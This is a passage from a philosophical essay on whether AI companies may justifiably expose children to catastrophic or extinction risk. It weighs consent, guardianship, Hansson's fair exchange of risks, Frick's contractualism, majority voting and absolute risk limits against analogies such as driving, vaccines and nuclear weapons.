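Hansen and the young plaintiffs asked the government to reduce a danger, and nobody gave them the authority to accept it for other children. A guardian for children exposed to AI could have a similar role, perhaps with the power to delay a training run until the developer met certain safety conditions. That would require authority to protect children, which is much easier to defend than authority to risk their lives. But if the guardian didn't object, the developer would still lack permission from anyone entitled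 to give it, and would need another justification for going ahead.

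## Justifying a risk that nobody can authorize

A developer without valid permission to expose children to AI risk can still argue that the exposure is justified. Under Premise 8, this argument fails because nobody may impose a grave risk on a person unless that person or a proxy has authorized it. The obvious objection is that such premises forbid far too much.

### Risks that children already face

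About 3 million people die in the United States each year, close to 40,000 of them on the roads. At that rate, an American child has about a 1 percent chance of eventually dying in a crash. Her parents may have chosen to drive her, but nobody asked their permission for other people to drive. Power stations and trucks pollute the air she breathes, and nine countries keep nuclear weapons that could kill her and most of her friends within hours.

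Philosophers have long known that theories of rights have difficulty handling risk. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that a person's right not to be killed can't include a right against every act that might kill her, or nobody could drive in the town where she lives. Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm has to be before imposing it stops violating someone's rights. Hansson doubts that theories of rights offer a principled way to draw this line, since even stealing a penny traditionally counts as a violation under them. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, examines moral principles meant to avoid adding up harms and benefits across people. She concludes that those that actually avoid it work only in a few unusual cases, and would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risky conduct.

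Limiting premise 8 to grave risks is not enough to avoid this problem. One car trip adds almost nothing to a child's danger, but if we should judge AI companies by the danger they create together, we should judge drivers the same way, and together they create a risk of about 1 percent.

Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, thinks the difference is control. A driver who pays attention and obeys the traffic rules can be fairly sure of not hitting a pedestrian who also obeys them, and a ban on driving would restrict people's freedom too much. Steigleder requires a special justification for risks that the person acting can't control or that could harm a great many people. He admits that the driving example is controversial, and with 40,000 deaths a year, drivers' control seems far from complete. Still, by his test advanced AI needs a special justification and driving doesn't, because the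 worry about AI is that its developers may not be able to control it.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case for premise 8, since the risk is grave and no parent agreed to it. Someone who accepts the premise can reply that keeping the weapons is wrong too, and that a practice isn't permissible just because governments get away with it. Most defenders of nuclear weapons say the weapons deter wars that would be even more dangerous. This defense tries to justify the risk without claiming that anyone consented to it. If it works for even one grave risk, premise 8 is false as stated, and whether companies may impose AI risk on children depends on whether they have an equally good justification.

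### Why consent doesn't work for whole populations

Informed consent comes from medicine, where a doctor proposes something to one patient, who can say no. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016), in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, agree with Hansson that it is unsuitable when exposure is collective, though a worker or a customer might still be able to consent. One reason is that a doctor knows who her patient is, whereas the builders of a chemical plant can't list everyone it will affect. This is less of a problem for AI, since a risk of extinction affects everyone alive.

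The bigger problem is that consent gives each person a veto. Hansson imagines a man forbidding his neighbor to drive, and the neighbor forbidding him to heat his house with coal, until they have created "a society of stalemates". According to Häggström, Hansson thinks anything weaker than a veto doesn't deserve to be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Asking for consent also limits people to accepting or rejecting a finished proposal. A mother might want AI development to proceed more slowly, but she can't choose that if nobody has offered it.

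Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, finds differences between medicine and technology besides the number of people affected. Almost everyone agrees that medicine should make people healthy, but people often disagree about what a new technology is for. Opponents of antennas for 3G phones, for example, dismissed them as "games-antennas for addicted consumers". Researchers also test drugs under controlled conditions, so a patient usually gets a fairly uniform description of the risks and only has to judge whether they are worth taking. Risk estimates for a new technology depend on assumptions about how people will use it and what might go wrong. A patient who goes to a doctor has also already accepted the basic premises of medicine, but a person who lives near an antenna may not have accepted those of telecommunications.

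Asveld concludes that technology needs more public debate than medicine does, including about whether to build something at all, but that an individual's answer should be less binding. She reasons that a layperson's answer mixes values with factual judgments that experts can probably make better. This argument is less convincing for AI, because experts' estimates of the danger range from almost nothing to near certainty, and their answers presumably mix facts and values too.

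The closest precedent for AI may be geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the climate to counter global warming. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong distinguishes three kinds of consent that might make it legitimate. Explicit consent from everyone affected is practically impossible to get, and people who don't exist yet can't give it. Implied consent is inferred from other risks people have accepted, such as driving. Wong objects that this inference assumes a common scale for very different risks and lets experts decide for other people. It makes even less sense for toddlers, who ride in cars without having accepted the risk.

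Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions. It can apply to a toddler, because a guardian can ask what the child would accept if she understood the choice. But Wong points out that if good values make the imagined agreement fair, those values may provide the whole justification, which would make the agreement redundant. In the terms used here, hypothetical consent can't authorize anything and is at best a way of stating a justification.

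Häggström also gives up on individual consent for AI, but he doesn't conclude that companies may do as they like. He compares AI companies to a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he may jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, the companies don't ask the people they put at risk.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own solution starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. He then asks when that right can be overridden. He rejects the rule that the total benefits must outweigh the total risks, because it would let a factory endanger its neighbors for the profit of people who live far away. He also rejects the rule that every risk must benefit the person exposed to it. A pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's drive to the cinema, so this rule would stop all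 traffic.

Hansson proposes judging whole systems of risk instead. Suppose you live near a factory whose products you never use, while someone else lives near a factory that makes things you buy, and perhaps uses what your local factory makes. Each of you bears a small risk for the other, and over many such exchanges everyone may be better off. Hansson also requires fairness, because a society could give its lower class all the dangerous jobs and leave them only slightly better off than if they lived outside it. He would therefore permit exposing a person to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

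Children can benefit from such a system before they are old enough to impose risks themselves. A six-year-old doesn't drive, but an ambulance may save her life, and trucks bring her food. Steigleder objects that some people never drive, and that it is hard to tell whether all the risks people impose on one another balance out. But roads probably pass Hansson's test for most children, especially where governments make drivers slow down near schools.

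Whether AI passes depends on what counts as the system. Modern technology as a whole has greatly benefited children, close to half of whom used to die before growing up. If advanced AI counts as just another part of that technology, it passes easily, but so would almost any new danger, including one that destroyed all those benefits. It is better to separate a practice from the particular risks people take within it, as Steigleder does. He thinks a market economy may be justified and that it needs financial markets, but he doesn't think this justifies every risk traders impose on outsiders. Similarly, children could keep their vaccines, schools and existing AI tools without anyone building a superintelligence.

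Taken on its own, AI development doesn't look much like an exchange. A few companies endanger everyone, and the girl in Nairobi can't impose a comparable risk on them. The executives' children face the same danger she does, so in one sense the risk is fairly distributed. But those children will inherit stock in the companies, while the girl in Nairobi may get very little even if all goes well.

Governments could fix part of this problem by taxing the companies heavily and guaranteeing every child access to new treatments. A child would still have to gain enough to make the risk worthwhile for her, and whether she would depends on the same disputed assumptions as Bostrom's model. Hansson's rule does change what a company has to prove, because the company must justify exposing that particular child, and large total benefits for humanity aren't enough.

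### A gamble that every guardian could accept

Johann Frick, whose example of a million children with a deadly virus came up earlier, argues that we should judge a risk by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome (*Contractualism and social risk*, 2015). Contractualists hold that an act is right if people can justify it to each person it affects. They compare individuals' claims one at a time and don't add them up. In an example from Rüger, they would save one woman from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of other people a mild headache.

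In the virus example, Frick prefers the vaccine with a 0.1 percent risk of death to the one that saves every child but paralyzes a leg. Every guardian would also pick the riskier vaccine if she cared only about her own child. About 1,000 children would die, but the doctors could truthfully tell each bereaved family that they had chosen the vaccine in that child's interest.

They couldn't say this about a third vaccine, which also saves 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 the doctors can already name. Frick would choose the first vaccine instead, even though the third has the same expected number of deaths as the second.

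A guardian could also authorize the second vaccine, because it offers her child a direct benefit and is better than the alternatives. If there were no time to ask the guardians, their all having good reason to agree would largely justify the vaccination. The same justification would apply to an early AI launch if it were the best option for each child. But if a child would do better with a later launch, or with none, launching early is not in her interest. That prevents her guardian from authorizing the risk, and it also undermines this justification.

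Frick's approach also applies when people's interests conflict, and in those cases it can go against children's interests. As Rüger describes it, the right choice then satisfies the strongest individual claim, measured by what each person can expect to gain or lose. Suppose a man is about to die. Launching a superintelligence now would give him 20 more years if it went well, but it has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone. A healthy girl with 70 years ahead of her gains nothing from an immediate launch. His claim is stronger, because he can expect to gain 19.6 years (0.98 × 20), while she can expect to lose 1.4 years (0.02 × 70).

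His claim is much stronger than hers. Contractualists don't add claims up, so it makes no difference that billions of other people would also lose by the launch, as long as none of them has a stronger claim than his. His claim would remain stronger than the girl's until the risk reached about 22 percent. Hardly anyone would accept a one-in-five chance of human extinction to save one man. A defender of Frick could let numbers count in extreme cases, but would then have to give up the idea that a risk is acceptable whenever taking it satisfies the strongest individual claim.

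### How AI differs from the vaccine

Frick stipulates that the second vaccine fails one time in a thousand, a rate that a real trial could measure. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe this way. If a guardian found estimates of 0.1 percent and 20 percent equally believable, she would have to treat the risk as about 10 percent, and she would have little confidence in that figure.

People also reasonably want more certainty when more is at stake. Hansson gives the example of a man who checks a revolver, finds it empty and says he knows it isn't loaded. He can still object if someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that because the possible harms of artificial general intelligence are existential, its developers should have to show that the risks are manageable, though it doesn't follow that governments should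 prohibit it. Häggström also puts the burden of proof on developers. Putting it there seems right, particularly for children, who can't check the evidence themselves.

Another difference is that the children in Frick's example will die soon without a vaccine, whereas most healthy children will live to old age without superintelligence. Suppose the virus killed people only at eighty. A vaccine that might kill a child immediately could still be worth having, but a six-year-old could wait until she was forty to take it, by which time scientists might have made it safer.

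An AI catastrophe could also destroy the society that ought to compensate for the harm. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. Ten million people live under the flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, and compensating for one injury would take $500,000. Judged by each person's prospects beforehand, paying everyone 50 cents in advance is as good as promising $500,000 to anyone who gets hurt. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already had his 50 cents. He concludes that Frick's approach can't explain what people owe to the victims of a risk that was worth taking.

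Steigleder similarly allows a society to impose lasting risks on its members if this is the only way to prevent greater ones, but only if the society acts as an insurer and helps those who are harmed. No payment could compensate a child who died because the vaccine failed, but other people could at least look after her family. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A company can only offer a child some benefit in advance for that risk, like Jeb's 50 cents. Victims of a smaller catastrophe could be compensated, but Anthropic's warning that insurers might be unable to cover one suggests that they shouldn't count on it.

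### Deciding by majority

Häggström wants the public to decide collectively whether AI companies may go ahead with their plans. He expects those plans to disrupt the labor market and transform every part of society even if nothing goes badly wrong, so proceeding without democratic consent seems unjust to him. He says a proper decision would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition being met.

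*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of reasons for letting the public rather than experts decide which values AI systems should follow: experts might make worse decisions, for example by increasing inequality, and imposing values on people may be wrong whatever the results. Both reasons extend to decisions about risk. The first is doubtful, because voters might misjudge the danger more badly than experts would. The second is stronger. Informed people disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much its benefits are worth, yet somebody has to decide, and a fair vote at least treats the adults who disagree as equals.

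Children have no vote, and the adults who vote on their behalf may want AI's benefits sooner than is good for a child. This is true of every law, and people mostly tolerate it because children grow up and can then change the laws they dislike. Majority rule is much easier to justify to the losing side when that side can try again later. A six-year-old who thinks her parents' generation spent too little on schools can vote to spend more when she grows up, but she can't reverse a decision that leads to extinction.

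Perhaps each person's say should depend on how much she has at stake. Children would then need representatives with a lot of influence, since they have the most years to lose. A vote would also have to include people in countries that don't build advanced AI, because an American majority can't speak for children in Kenya.

Even a perfectly fair vote can't make it permissible for a town to take a healthy boy's kidney. If several AI policies would each give children acceptable prospects, a vote is a good way to choose among them, and it gives the result a legitimacy that a company's decision doesn't have. But a majority vote can't justify a policy that exposes children to a risk nobody can defend to them.

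### Can a risk be too large to justify?

There may be a limit above which no benefit or vote could justify a risk, but that limit can't be zero. Häggström notes that even crossing a street might start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War. He wouldn't object to an AI model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilization. His own limit is far higher than that but far below the present risk from AI, which he thinks is more than 10 percent.

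The best argument for an absolute limit starts from the reason people normally rely on averages, which is that good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many cases. In one of Hansson's examples, a region expects 400 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are optional and 300 if they are compulsory. There are so many crashes that requiring seat belts will quite reliably save about 100 lives a year. The same can hold for a long series of unrelated decisions, where gains in some make up for losses in others. But Hansson argues that nothing could cancel out a nuclear war, even if people based every decision in the world on averages. Someone who stakes everything on one favorable bet and loses can't make the later bets that might have made up for the loss.

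This argument supports a limit well below the risk that expected benefits alone would permit. It doesn't establish where the limit is or that staking everything is always wrong. A patient with a fatal disease, for example, may reasonably stake his life on one operation.

The best argument against an absolute limit is that doing without AI could be more dangerous. Aaronson defends his 2 percent by arguing that many other things threaten humanity and AI might save people from them. Suppose that nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers have a 3 percent chance of causing extinction this century, and that advanced AI would halve that risk. If the AI had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, building it would reduce the total risk to about 2.5 percent. A ban on imposing a 1 percent risk of extinction would then leave every child in more danger. A supporter of the ban could say that causing a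 catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one, but the same children face both dangers, and a guardian would be unlikely to choose the larger one because nobody would be to blame for it.

However, this argument justifies only as much AI risk as the AI removes elsewhere. In the example, building the AI makes children safer only if its own risk is below about 1.5 percent. If safety from other dangers is the only benefit, Aaronson's 2 percent risk is justified only if those dangers exceed 2 percent, and a 20 percent risk only if the world is already extremely dangerous. The argument also doesn't favor haste. A 3 percent risk over a century is about 0.03 percent a year, and AI would remove only half of it. A year's delay would therefore make children safer if it reduced the risk from AI by more than about 0.015 percentage points.

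A more defensible limit would forbid anyone from raising children's overall chance of dying in a catastrophe by more than a very small amount. This would permit AI that made the world safer, but it would still forbid accepting much extra danger for the sake of cures or wealth. Steigleder similarly thinks governments should err on the side of doing too much against catastrophic risks, unless their measures carry catastrophic risks of their own.

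That is hard on people who will die without a cure. Steigleder considers a parent speeding to the hospital with a badly injured child. He is inclined to say the parent may break the speed limit only as far as the parent can still control the extra risk of an accident, because the people on the street have rights too. On that view, developers could hurry for a dying girl's sake only as long as they could control what they were building.
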